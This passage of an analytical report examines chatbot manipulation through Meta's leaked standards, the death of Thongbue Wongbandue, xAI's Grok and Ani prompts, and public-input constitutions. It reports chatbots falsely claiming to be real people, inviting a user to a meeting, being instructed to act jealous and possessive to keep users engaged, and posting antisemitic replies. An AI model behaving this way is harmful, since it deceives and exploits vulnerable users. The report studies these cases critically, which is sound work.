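A developer could adapt these methods to the farewell case with fairly little effort. It could give the model the system prompt of each persona it plans to release, have simulated users say goodnight after conversations of different lengths, and count how often the model tries to keep them talking. This would measure the model's tendency to do so under the same instructions it will have with real users. But the developer would first have to decide that this behavior is a fault. If a persona's instructions ask for clinginess, a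 high score would only show that the model was following them.

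## Meta's leaked standards and what they permitted

Meta set out which chatbot replies counted as faults in an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Reuters obtained a copy and described it on 14 August 2025, in a story that Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The full text isn't public, so outsiders know it only from the passages that Reuters and later reporters chose to quote. Reporters tend to pick the most shocking passages, and a document of more than 200 pages may well contain sensible rules that nobody has written about.

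### Limits, not ideals

The standards cover the general assistant Meta AI and the company's other chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the standards. The standards define which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the models. An entry can include a user's request, sample replies marked acceptable or unacceptable, and a reason. For example, if a user asks for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift, the standards allow the chatbot to respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

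According to the document, acceptable replies aren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter who broke the story, said in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) that "acceptable" covers replies that are a little unfortunate but not bad enough for Meta to adjust the model.

Marking limits this way is reasonable, because people who review thousands of replies need to know which ones to reject, and a company can set higher aims elsewhere. But a limit doesn't discourage replies that fall just inside it, so a model trained on users' ratings could learn to flirt as much as the limit allows.

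### Romance with children and labelled falsehoods

The passage that caused the most outrage allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." Another allowed it to tell children they were attractive, and a sample reply to an eight-year-old did so in adoring language. But the standards prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

Most critics objected to the sexual exploitation of children, but the passage also bears on manipulation. Romantic talk can win the trust of a child, who has little experience to judge it by. Horwitz is confident that Meta would not allow a human user to talk to a child like this. On this point, then, Meta held its own chatbots to a lower standard than its users. For the pictures of Swift, the standard was stricter for Meta AI, since Horwitz thinks users could post some images that it may not make. Evelyn Douek,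 who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform letting a user post troubling material is different from the platform producing it.

The standards also let Meta AI write false statements if it acknowledged that they were untrue. For instance, it could write an article alleging that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added a disclaimer. Satire and fiction need some of this freedom, and a labelled falsehood shouldn't deceive anyone who reads the label. However, a disclaimer only corrects a belief, and a story can still affect the emotions of someone who knows it is made up, as films often do.

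A stricter rule barred Meta AI from giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice in words such as "I recommend". This would prevent it from telling a man to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets, but not from frightening him about them.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

On the same day, Reuters published a second story by Horwitz, about a man who believed that a Meta chatbot was a real woman. Thongbue Wongbandue, whose case opens the law-journal article *Stealing Hearts* (2026), was a 76-year-old retired chef from Piscataway, New Jersey. He had survived a stroke at 68 and had recently been showing what looked like symptoms of dementia and getting lost in his own neighborhood.

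Wongbandue had been chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a persona, or character a chatbot is instructed to play. The chatbot wrote, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It gave him a street address in New York and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss when he arrived. According to Horwitz, Wongbandue had mentioned his stroke and confusion during the conversation, and only the chatbot had directly suggested physical romance.

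In March 2025, he packed a suitcase and told his wife he was going to visit a friend in New York. His family spent a day trying to keep him at home and called the police. He left that evening, fell, and injured his head and neck. He died three days later, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI.

Wongbandue fell on his way to a meeting that the chatbot had invented. Horwitz acknowledges that bad luck played a large part, and a man in poor health could have fallen on any errand. But under the test El-Sayed and colleagues proposed, the chatbot's messages would have been manipulative even if he had come home safely, because they misrepresented the facts and left him less able to decide whether to go.

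Meta's products carry a disclaimer that their information may not be accurate or appropriate. The family argued that this wasn't enough, and that a chatbot should answer "no" when someone asks whether it is a real person. His daughter Julie told Reuters she could understand a chatbot trying to hold a user's attention, perhaps to sell something, but called the invitation to visit "insane".

### Silence next to permission

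The passages Reuters quoted from the standards don't cover whether a chatbot may claim to be a real person or invite a user to meet it. But Horwitz calls flirting "fully acceptable and fully baked in" to Meta's companions, and says that conversations with them tend to become flirtatious unless the user objects.

When the standards permit a behavior, somebody has usually considered it and decided to allow it, so one can ask them why. A behavior the standards don't mention may have been overlooked. Perhaps nobody at Meta imagined that a chatbot would give out a street address. During training, a reviewer can approve a reply without much thought if the standards mark it as acceptable, but has to use their own judgment if the standards don't mention that sort of reply.

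In Wongbandue's case, the lack of a rule against claiming to be real was dangerous because Meta's standards also permitted chatbots to play romantic roles. A chatbot playing a flirtatious young woman is more likely to claim to be human than one helping someone split a restaurant bill, because "Yes, I'm real" is the character's natural answer when somebody asks. A developer that permits such a role therefore also has to decide when the chatbot should drop it. Sparrow's rule against pretending to have a human identity would have forbidden the claim to be real. It might also have forbidden the invitation to visit an apartment, since a chatbot doesn't have one.

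If one of Meta's flirtatious personas gave a lonely adult the farewell reply, a reviewer using the standards would probably approve it. Sadness suits a romantic character, and no reported passage forbids a chatbot from pressing an adult to keep talking. The reviewer might find the reply clingy, but approval means only that a reply is tolerable.

Google's guidelines for Gemini also permit the same reply, because they don't cover it. Meta's position is worse for the user because the company had accepted a romantic style in which such pleas are expected, and apparently set no limit on them.

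### How Meta explained the passages

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the examples about children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. The company removed the passages after Reuters asked about them in early August. Stone said that Meta's policies already prohibited sexualized role play between adults and minors, but admitted that the company had enforced them inconsistently.

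In a longer statement quoted by Fox News, a spokesperson distinguished Meta's policies from "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" that its teams had written about hypothetical situations. But Horwitz describes the standards as an operational document that Meta used to train its model, which weakens this distinction. A contractor who has to judge a particular reply will probably follow an example that matches it, even if a general policy elsewhere contradicts that example. The statement also doesn't explain how the lawyers, engineers and ethicist came to approve a document containing these passages, though some of them may not have read all 200 pages.

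Stone said Meta hadn't revised the other passages Reuters had asked about, and the company declined to share the updated document. Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, found it understandable that Meta kept the standards confidential, but frustrating because documents like this are among the best guides to how a chatbot can be expected to behave. Companies may unfortunately respond to the leak by writing less down, since detailed examples can embarrass them and a vague list of prohibited content gives reporters little to quote. But if Meta had published its examples, someone outside the company would probably have objected to the passages about children much sooner.

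### Questions from officials

State officials had complained to Meta before the leak. In May 2025, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Demands Meta Halt AI Role-Playing Feature* (2025) announced a letter from a 28-state coalition expressing concern about reports that Meta AI exposed children to sexually explicit content.

The day after Reuters published its stories, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he demanded every draft and version of the standards, a list of the products they governed, and documents showing who had decided to change them. He also demanded internal safety reviews that mentioned "in-person meetups", which could show whether Meta had foreseen a case like Wongbandue's. Meta declined to comment on the letter, according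 to Dawn (2025). Hawley later extended his inquiry to other companies.

In September, the Democratic senator Edward Markey (2025) asked Meta for a copy of the standards and an account of how examples got into them and who approved each one. The answer would help test Meta's explanation by showing whether a mistaken example could have been added unnoticed. Markey also asked whether the people who try to provoke bad replies before a product's release use the same document. If they do, they may not report a reply that the document wrongly marks as acceptable. Markey had urged Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots, and he complained that the company had disregarded him.

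### What the New Mexico case revealed

Internal messages from early 2024, when Meta released its companions, show that the company's staff had disagreed about romantic chatbots. New Mexico's attorney general obtained the messages for a lawsuit over child safety, and a filing that quoted them became public in January 2026. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) carries a Reuters report on the filing.

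In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that offering adults romantic chatbots that portrayed minors was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such chatbots. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that teenagers might come to use the companions mainly for sexual conversations, and asked whether Meta wanted the companions to be known for that. In March, one employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for parental controls but the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

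According to a summary of a 20 February 2024 meeting, cited in the filing, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to present its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship", to be less restrictive than staff had proposed, and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex.

The documents cited in the filing include nothing that Zuckerberg wrote, so these are other people's accounts of his views. Stone called the state's selection "cherry-picking". He pointed out that even these documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage chatbots for romantic purposes.

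Choice is a serious argument for permitting romantic chatbots for adults, since many people enjoy them and a ban would mean that Meta made the decision for them. But the argument only supports a chatbot that flirts when the user wants it to. According to Horwitz, Meta's companions flirt until the user tells them to stop. The chatbot had also told Wongbandue that it was real, so he did not choose a romance with a computer program.

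### New limits for teenagers

Meta announced its first changes within weeks of the leak. Income Magazine's *Meta limitează chatboturile AI pentru adolescenţi*, citing CNBC, describes them as temporary. Meta would train its chatbots to avoid romantic exchanges with minors and to direct minors to expert resources instead of discussing self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them. Teenagers would have access only to characters meant for education or developing skills.

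Business Insider obtained the guidelines that Meta's contractors were reportedly using after the leak. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* summarizes the excerpt that Business Insider published. Meta still divided replies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but it changed which replies were acceptable. The guidelines bar romantic role play if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, as well as advice to minors about romantic or intimate physical contact.

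In October, Meta announced a way for parents to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) presented this as an addition to existing protections. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters altogether. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta disclosed this quietly in an update to the October post, days before the New Mexico trial, and gave no date for a new version. Meta said the new characters would stick to topics such as sports and education. According to a Meta help page, users under 18 can chat only with Meta AI, not the characters.

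Suspending teenagers' access to the characters protects them better than a rule would, because it removes any chance of a character flirting with them. It also means Meta doesn't have to say how a character should treat a teenager who wants to leave.

For the assistant, which teenagers can still use, Meta has concentrated on informing parents. *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes alerts to parents when a child has a conversation about suicide or self-harm. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes controls that show parents the topics their children have asked about, but not the conversations. These measures could help in an emergency, but they wouldn't reveal much manipulation, because a parent who sees that a child asked about football and homework can't tell how the chatbot responded when the child said goodnight.

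EPIC, a privacy organization, reports that a court in New Mexico issued a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta in August 2026. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that New Mexico had also secured a direct ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot interactions with minors. He had hoped a wider settlement between Meta and other attorneys general would match that ban, but said it didn't.

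That settlement requires Meta to pay up to $17 billion. The terms listed in Texas Public Radio's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) don't mention chatbots, but one might incidentally help with the farewell case. Meta must block users under 18 from its platforms between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block. If the block also applies to the chatbots inside those apps, a chatbot's plea to stay up past midnight couldn't keep a teenager chatting.

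### What changed for adults

The reported changes for adults are much smaller. The Decoder reports that the Instagram profile of "Big sis Billie" is no longer active. Reuters also found dozens of flirtatious chatbots on Meta's platforms that imitated celebrities, including Swift and the actress Scarlett Johansson, and produced sexual images of them on request. Meta acknowledged that the images broke its rules and promised to strengthen its policies, which mainly protects the celebrities rather than the people talking to the chatbots.

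The Independent's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* notes that the suspension also covers people who claim to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction technology classifies as teenagers. An adult might therefore get the stronger protections by mistake.

The later contractor guidelines reportedly set limits by age. An age limit is fairly easy to state, and few people would defend romantic conversations between chatbots and children, but a rule for minors would not have protected Wongbandue, who was 76. Adults can be vulnerable because of dementia, grief or loneliness, which a company usually can't detect from a date of birth.

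Meta could forbid all its chatbot personas to claim to be real people or to propose meeting users, whatever the user's age. Such a rule would not require Meta to work out who is vulnerable, and adults who wanted a flirtatious chatbot could still have one.

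## What Grok's system prompts say

xAI has voluntarily published some of its instructions to Grok, whereas Meta's standards became public through a leak. xAI started publishing only after undisclosed changes to the instructions had embarrassed the company twice.

In February 2025, users of X, the social network owned by xAI's founder Elon Musk, found that Grok had briefly stopped naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* traces this to an edit of the system prompt, which xAI blamed on an employee who had come from OpenAI. On 14 May, the Grok bot that answers posts on X started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked about it. xAI said, in a statement quoted by IT-Online, that an unauthorized change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political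 topic.

xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing prompts without a review, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. This was a sensible response, since in both episodes somebody had changed what Grok told people about politics and most users couldn't have known why.

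### The published instructions

Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版*, a Chinese guide to the first release, lists prompts for the chat assistant, the bot on X, a research feature called DeepSearch and an X feature called Grok Explain. The files are templates in which xAI's software includes or leaves out some passages depending on, for example, whether the chatbot's memory is on.

*xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* (techyes) reports that xAI's May 2025 prompt for the bot on X told Grok it was "extremely skeptical", including of authority, and should hold to truth-seeking and neutrality. The main prompt for Grok 4, which Willison copied to GitHub in July (simonw, 2025), is mostly about tools and subscriptions. For controversial questions that need a search, it tells Grok to find sources representing all sides and to assume that subjective views in the media are biased. It also lets Grok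 make politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated. The bot on X had similar instructions that month and was also told to "never berate or refuse the user", according to a copy that *How Grok was Freed* (aicentral) reproduced without vouching for it.

xAI soon added a line about independence. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said and aligned itself with that. The new line, which Willison (2025) quotes, required Grok's answers to come from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This protects users to some extent, because a chatbot that presents its owner's opinions as its own can influence people without their knowing whose views they are getting.

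A fuller version of the main prompt, from December 2025, opens with safety instructions that override everything else. The GitHub user pre63 posted it in *Safety Instructions*. xAI hasn't confirmed that it is genuine, although one line matches an instruction described in the company's risk framework. Under these instructions, Grok is to refuse requests that show clear intent to commit serious crimes, such as sexual exploitation of children, terrorism, hacking and making chemical weapons. Otherwise, it is to assume good intent and enforce no additional content policies.

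Nothing in the December prompt mentions manipulation, emotional influence or dependence on the chatbot. Three lines come close:

- Grok must not help with "social engineering attacks", which means tricking people into handing over things like passwords. This is a ban on users manipulating other people.
- Grok must not moralize or lecture when a user asks something edgy. This rules out one way of making people feel guilty.
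- Grok must answer factual questions truthfully and "not deceive or deliberately mislead the user".

Of the three lines, only the one about deception covers much manipulation of the user. xAI may have added other lines since. A third-party collection, *System Prompts Leaks*, lists later prompts for Grok 4.2 with several personalities, and xAI has released newer models since then.

### Whether a duty to seek truth is enough

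A defender of xAI could argue that a chatbot devoted to truth doesn't need a separate rule against manipulation, because manipulators depend on people not seeing things as they are. The argument works for lies, and also for some half-truths, because "deliberately mislead" is broader than "lie". If Grok scared a man into stopping his blood-pressure tablets with a lopsided account of the risks, it would arguably be misleading him, even if every sentence were accurate.

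But truth-seeking is mainly about how Grok forms its own views, while manipulation is about how it treats a user's reasoning. Suppose a man tells Grok that the moon landings were faked. Grok could describe the rock samples the astronauts brought back, or it could tell him that his children will grow up to be ashamed of him. Either reply might change his mind, but only the rock samples give him a reason to believe the landings happened. Being sure it is right might even make a chatbot more likely to use shame to get the truth across.

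Telling Grok to be truthful only partly addresses flattery. Grok shouldn't call a bad business plan brilliant, but it could truthfully praise a user's sense of humor whenever he seemed about to log off. The instruction addresses pressure even less, because much of it takes the form of requests and questions, which can't be false.

In the farewell case, the December rule might stop Grok from saying "I will be sad", since Grok 4.20 denied having first-person experiences when xAI tested it. The rule doesn't cover asking the user to stay, so it is an indirect rule in the sense used earlier. It is broader than Sparrow's rule about feelings because it covers every kind of falsehood, but it doesn't stop Grok from building a relationship with the user.

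### The prompts xAI didn't publish

In July 2025, xAI added "companions" to Grok, animated characters that users can talk to. The best known is Ani, a 22-year-old woman. Some of her instructions soon became public, and MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* described her as "codependent" in the week of the launch. In August, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for Ani and several other personas, including a doctor, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist.

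For the Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin later obtained and verified source code from the website. xAI had instructed its companion Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be extremely jealous and possessive. It instructed another companion to leave users "breathless and wanting more", and another to add a fun question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that xAI deliberately instructed Ani to hook users and keep them chatting. They also report, citing two unnamed people, that Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok.

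An undated copy of Ani's full prompt circulates online as *xAI Ani System Prompt*. Nobody seems to have verified all of it, but it contains the lines that the Post quotes. In it, xAI casts Ani as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a committed, codependent relationship. She grew up in a small town with a dog named Dominus, wears a black dress, and has listed likes and dislikes. These instructions would break all four of Sparrow's rules about self-presentation.

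The conspiracy theorist persona is hard to reconcile with a duty to seek truth. According to 404 Media, its prompt told it to convince users of theories such as the existence of a secret global cabal, to believe these theories sincerely, and to keep users engaged by asking follow-up questions. However, Social Media Today listed the persona as still in development, so it may never have reached the public in that form.

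### Saying goodnight to Ani

The circulated prompt has no line about goodbyes, but it describes Ani as a codependent girlfriend who expects undivided adoration, so it is easy to infer that she wouldn't just wish the user a cheerful goodnight. A reviewer could tolerate a clingy reply from Meta's flirtatious personas, but xAI asked for the kind of character who gives one. Ani's prompt is therefore the clearest example so far of a developer permitting such replies through its instructions.

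Ani might not need to say that she is sad, because xAI gave her an animated body that can show sadness and other emotions. In the prompt, xAI also tells her to act on her feelings rather than say them out loud. A developer could therefore ban every written claim to have feelings and still have a character who looks sad when the user tries to end the conversation.

Ani's prompt instructs her to shout expletives when she feels jealous, and at least one user has described a similar reaction. For *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, a New York Times report, Conger interviewed Carlos, who had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day. Carlos told Ani that he was married and didn't want their future conversations to be intimate. By his account, she "went berserk", swearing at him and expressing jealousy, and took it as an insult when he pointed out that she was an AI companion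 and this was real life. He eventually deleted his chat history. This is one man's recollection, and it doesn't show how often Ani behaves like this.

### Companions as fiction for adults

Supporters of companion chatbots would say that none of this is manipulation, because the user knows that Ani is a cartoon and has chosen to play along. Jealous lovers are common in novels and operas, and nobody thinks a novelist manipulates her readers by writing one. A ban on possessive characters would spoil a story that some adults want, perhaps for good reasons. Alex Cardinell, the founder of Nomi AI, which makes romantic chatbots, told Conger that many of his users are divorced or widowed, and that talking to an AI can be a safer outlet than meeting people in person. "You can withdraw consent extremely safely by just closing the app," he said. Another user, Vivian, said that talking daily to Valentine,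 Ani's male counterpart, had made her happier and that she had started writing poetry again. Musk predicts that the companions will raise the birth rate.

This is a good defense of romantic fiction and a good reply to people who simply find Ani distasteful. It also suggests that a blanket rule against claiming feelings would be a mistake for a product like this, because a character who kept denying her feelings would be a poor one.

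But unlike the jealous lover in a novel, who is jealous of another character, Ani is jealous of people in the user's own life, and if she persuades him to stay up, he is tired at work the next day. A user who agrees to hear a story about a possessive girlfriend hasn't necessarily agreed to let her manage his evenings.

Cardinell's point about closing the app also depends on the app being easy to close. Users can still leave whenever they like, but a plea to stay makes that harder by appealing to guilt, particularly for someone lonely. According to online guides that Conger cites, the companions also award points for long conversations, and users unlock more explicit content as they progress.

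For consent to mean much, a user also has to be able to change the terms. People who act out scenes together usually have some way of stepping out of them. Carlos tried to step out when he said he was married, but Ani stayed in character. In the circulated prompt, xAI tells her to avoid asking users whether they are comfortable with a topic, because this "feels unnatural". The user hasn't seen that instruction, and many of the prompt's other instructions come with a note not to mention them unless asked. He may therefore take the jealousy as a quirk of the character without realizing that it also serves to keep him talking.

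The part of the defense about adults is also weak in practice, because users only had to enter a birth year to show that they were over 18. When a tester for TechCentral, a 44-year-old mother, restarted Ani and claimed to be a boy in second grade, the flirting continued.

xAI could answer most of these objections without giving up the fiction. Ani could be as jealous as the story requires, but drop the act when the user says goodnight or asks to change the relationship. Some users would find this less realistic. They could be offered a setting that keeps her in character, and then the clinginess would at least be something they had chosen.

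xAI doesn't appear to have announced a change of this kind. Siddiqui and colleagues, writing in early 2026, quote the jealous instructions without mentioning any revision, and xAI didn't respond to their detailed questions.

### How far to trust a system prompt

System prompts have advantages as descriptions of how a chatbot should behave. They are much more specific than a list of values. xAI's phrase "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" is clear, whereas outsiders have to guess what Google means in practice when it says that it wants Gemini to be warm. System prompts are also the instructions the model actually receives, and a developer can remove a line, run the same conversations again and see what changes.

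But an outsider has to know which prompt was in use, and the texts that describe Grok became public in quite different ways.

| Text | How it became public | What bears on manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for the assistant and the X bot, from May 2025 | xAI published them on GitHub | Truth-seeking, neutrality and independent analysis |
| Lines that xAI blamed for the X bot's posts of July 2025 | xAI quoted them afterwards | An instruction to be engaging |
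| Safety block, December 2025 | pre63 posted it; xAI hasn't confirmed it | A ban on deceiving or deliberately misleading the user |
| Persona prompts, August 2025 | Grok's website exposed them | Jealousy, possessiveness and keeping users talking |
| Ani's full prompt, undated | An unverified copy circulates online | Codependence, and no checking whether the user is comfortable |

On 8 July 2025, the Grok bot on X began posting antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI tested variations of the prompt and blamed three lines, which Willison reproduces in *14 posts tagged “grok”*. One told the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its values in order to engage users,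 and to reinforce their existing leanings. This explanation is evidence that a harmless-sounding instruction to be engaging, which plenty of companies might write, can make a chatbot more sycophantic, although xAI was explaining its own failure and didn't show the effect of each line separately.

The lines xAI blamed weren't in the prompts it had published, although less than two months earlier it had promised that the public could review every change. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of the published prompts for the line about political correctness and couldn't find it. Before xAI's explanation, he had guessed that two of the published lines were at fault, and aicentral had concluded from the published file that a single line had transformed Grok. If xAI's account is right, both were looking at the wrong prompt.

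A system prompt is also only part of what shapes a chatbot. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a small edit could explain the July posts, because the same edit wouldn't push other companies' models into racism. On that view, much of the fault was in Grok's training, which a system prompt doesn't show. Prompts can also contradict themselves. The circulated version of Ani's prompt instructs her to chat as though she has just met the user and also to be his committed girlfriend, so the prompt alone doesn't determine which role the model plays.

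System prompts also don't last long. In July 2025, xAI told Grok not to search the web when users asked about its identity, and soon added the words "even when asked". A promise not to manipulate people would mean little if an employee could delete it in an afternoon, and in the February and May episodes employees made changes about as large without approval.

xAI also seems to have lost interest in publishing. In May 2025, techyes named xAI and Anthropic as two of the only major AI companies to have made their system prompts public. By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts for its chatbots. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the collection on GitHub, showed at the end of May 2026 that nobody had changed the files for six months, although xAI had released a new model in the meantime.

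Willison suggested in 2025 that the collection should update automatically whenever xAI puts a new prompt into use. This would have prevented the July confusion, but it would help people who talk to Ani only if xAI included the companions' prompts, which don't appear in SourcePulse's description of the files. The published prompts may therefore not cover a large part of what people use Grok for. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) cites a report that sexual and other "not safe for work" uses make up well over half of Grok's traffic, though that figure doesn't necessarily refer to conversations with companions.

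## What members of the public ask for

Developers' own staff wrote nearly all the rules described so far, including the instructions that made Ani jealous. Some researchers and companies have instead asked members of the public to draft or choose a model's principles. The resulting list is called a public-input constitution. The one that 1,002 Americans produced for an experimental model in 2023 does not contain the word "manipulation".

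### From votes to training principles

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, ran that experiment with Anthropic. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write that the result is, to their knowledge, the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

The participants were American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but not balanced by race because the survey company didn't track it. The survey was open only to people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot versions without this filter had attracted spam. The filter may have excluded the people most easily taken in by a chatbot that claims to be human.

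Participants used an online platform called Polis to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. They could agree, disagree or pass, and once they had cast at least 30 votes they could add their own statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that training couldn't carry out (such as having the AI report illegal activity), which left 275 statements.

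The researchers then looked for statements that people with different outlooks agreed on. They used participants' votes to place them on a two-dimensional map, with similar voters close together, and divided the map into clusters. This produced two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement *s* got a score for "group-aware consensus":

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

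Here *G* is the set of opinion groups, and *P* is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* agrees with the statement. Multiplying the probabilities lowers the score of statements that one group dislikes. If 86% of both groups agree, the score is 0.74. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.67, although about the same share of people agree overall.

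The median score was 0.70. Huang and colleagues counted 95 separate ideas in the constitution Anthropic was then using for Claude, so they kept the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction for comparing replies, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The final list has 75 principles.

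*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this objection, because the larger group can't outvote the smaller one. However, it only protects minorities that show up as a cluster. If members of a small community vote like their neighbors on most issues but differently on one that matters to them, the method doesn't protect them on that issue.

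### What the 75 principles cover

Several of the principles come close to manipulation without naming it. The chatbot should choose the reply that is:

- "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans";
- "least nasty and least leads a person on";
- most respectful of human autonomy;
- clearest about coming from an AI, and free of deception;
- "least likely to be used for scams".

The last of these is mainly about users manipulating other people. "Leads a person on" is an everyday phrase for a kind of manipulation, and it would describe a chatbot that pretends to be in love, so searching for the word "manipulation" misses some of what participants asked for. The principle on autonomy is also close to El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, which includes damage to people's autonomy in making decisions.

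At least ten principles require truth, accuracy or the avoidance of misinformation, but almost none deal with emotional reliance. One favors good mental health. Another has the chatbot send users to other sources, but for information rather than comfort. A third favors the reply with "the least jealousy towards humans". Ani's possessive girlfriend persona would violate that principle, though whoever proposed it was probably thinking of machines that resent humanity.

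Anthropic's own list of 58 principles, which Huang and colleagues call the Standard constitution, does mention manipulation. One principle tells the model to choose the reply least associated with "illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". Others closely resemble Sparrow's rules, and tell it to choose replies that don't imply feelings and are "least intended to build a relationship with the user". The public list has no equivalent of these. The researchers had suggested a statement that the AI shouldn't act as if it had a human identity, but it didn't become a principle of its own, presumably because it got too little support from at least one of the groups. "AI should have emotion" also failed because too few participants agreed with it.

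In the farewell case, the Standard constitution clearly favors "Goodnight, sleep well" over "I'll be sad, please stay". The public constitution probably does too, because the plain goodnight leaves the decision to leave with the user. But it also includes a principle favoring the "most friendly" reply, and someone could find the plea friendlier. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts for the model to resolve. During this kind of training, the model compares replies using one principle at a time, so friendliness carries as much weight as autonomy.

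The training may have barely covered a lonely person saying goodnight. The researchers used the same collection of harmful prompts for both constitutions, and a goodnight message isn't an obvious one to include.

### What the principles did to the model

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. The researchers didn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had investigated how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle. So even if the public constitution had forbidden manipulation, the experiment wouldn't have shown whether the ban worked.

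The researchers published some pairs of replies, chosen to show differences between the models. When asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model told one and the public model declined. The public list includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary", but the people who voted for it probably didn't want to stop chatbots from telling scary stories.

Another principle favors replies that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to get smarter with more data. The Standard model correctly replied that its knowledge didn't change with experience. Although the public model had many principles about honesty, it described itself less honestly here than the Standard model did. A few hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that a model can learn something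 from a short phrase that voters didn't intend. That would be a problem for a principle about caring or friendliness too.

### Meta's forum on human-like chatbots

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked people about human-like chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a weekend of online discussion with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The researchers weighted participants' answers to match each country's population. A control group of 1,108 people answered the surveys without taking part in the discussions.

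Participants rated 38 proposals prepared for them, before and after deliberating. They read arguments for and against the proposals, discussed them in small groups by video, and questioned experts. The table gives the rounded percentages in favor before and after deliberation for the proposals most closely related to manipulation and attachment.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
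|---|---|---|---|---|
| As human-like as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
| As human-like as possible, if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Using emotional cues to direct the conversation and give support, only if the user is informed | 64 → 68 | 67 → 76 | 58 → 69 | 55 → 61 |
| Using "conversational tactics" to draw out the user's deepest thoughts and feelings and give support, only if the user is informed | 64 → 71 | 56 → 56 | 58 → 66 | 57 → 56 |
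| Limiting chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Letting informed users use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
| Letting users interact in any way they desire within legal bounds, informed or not | 65 → 64 | 50 → 47 | 50 → 48 | 46 → 42 |

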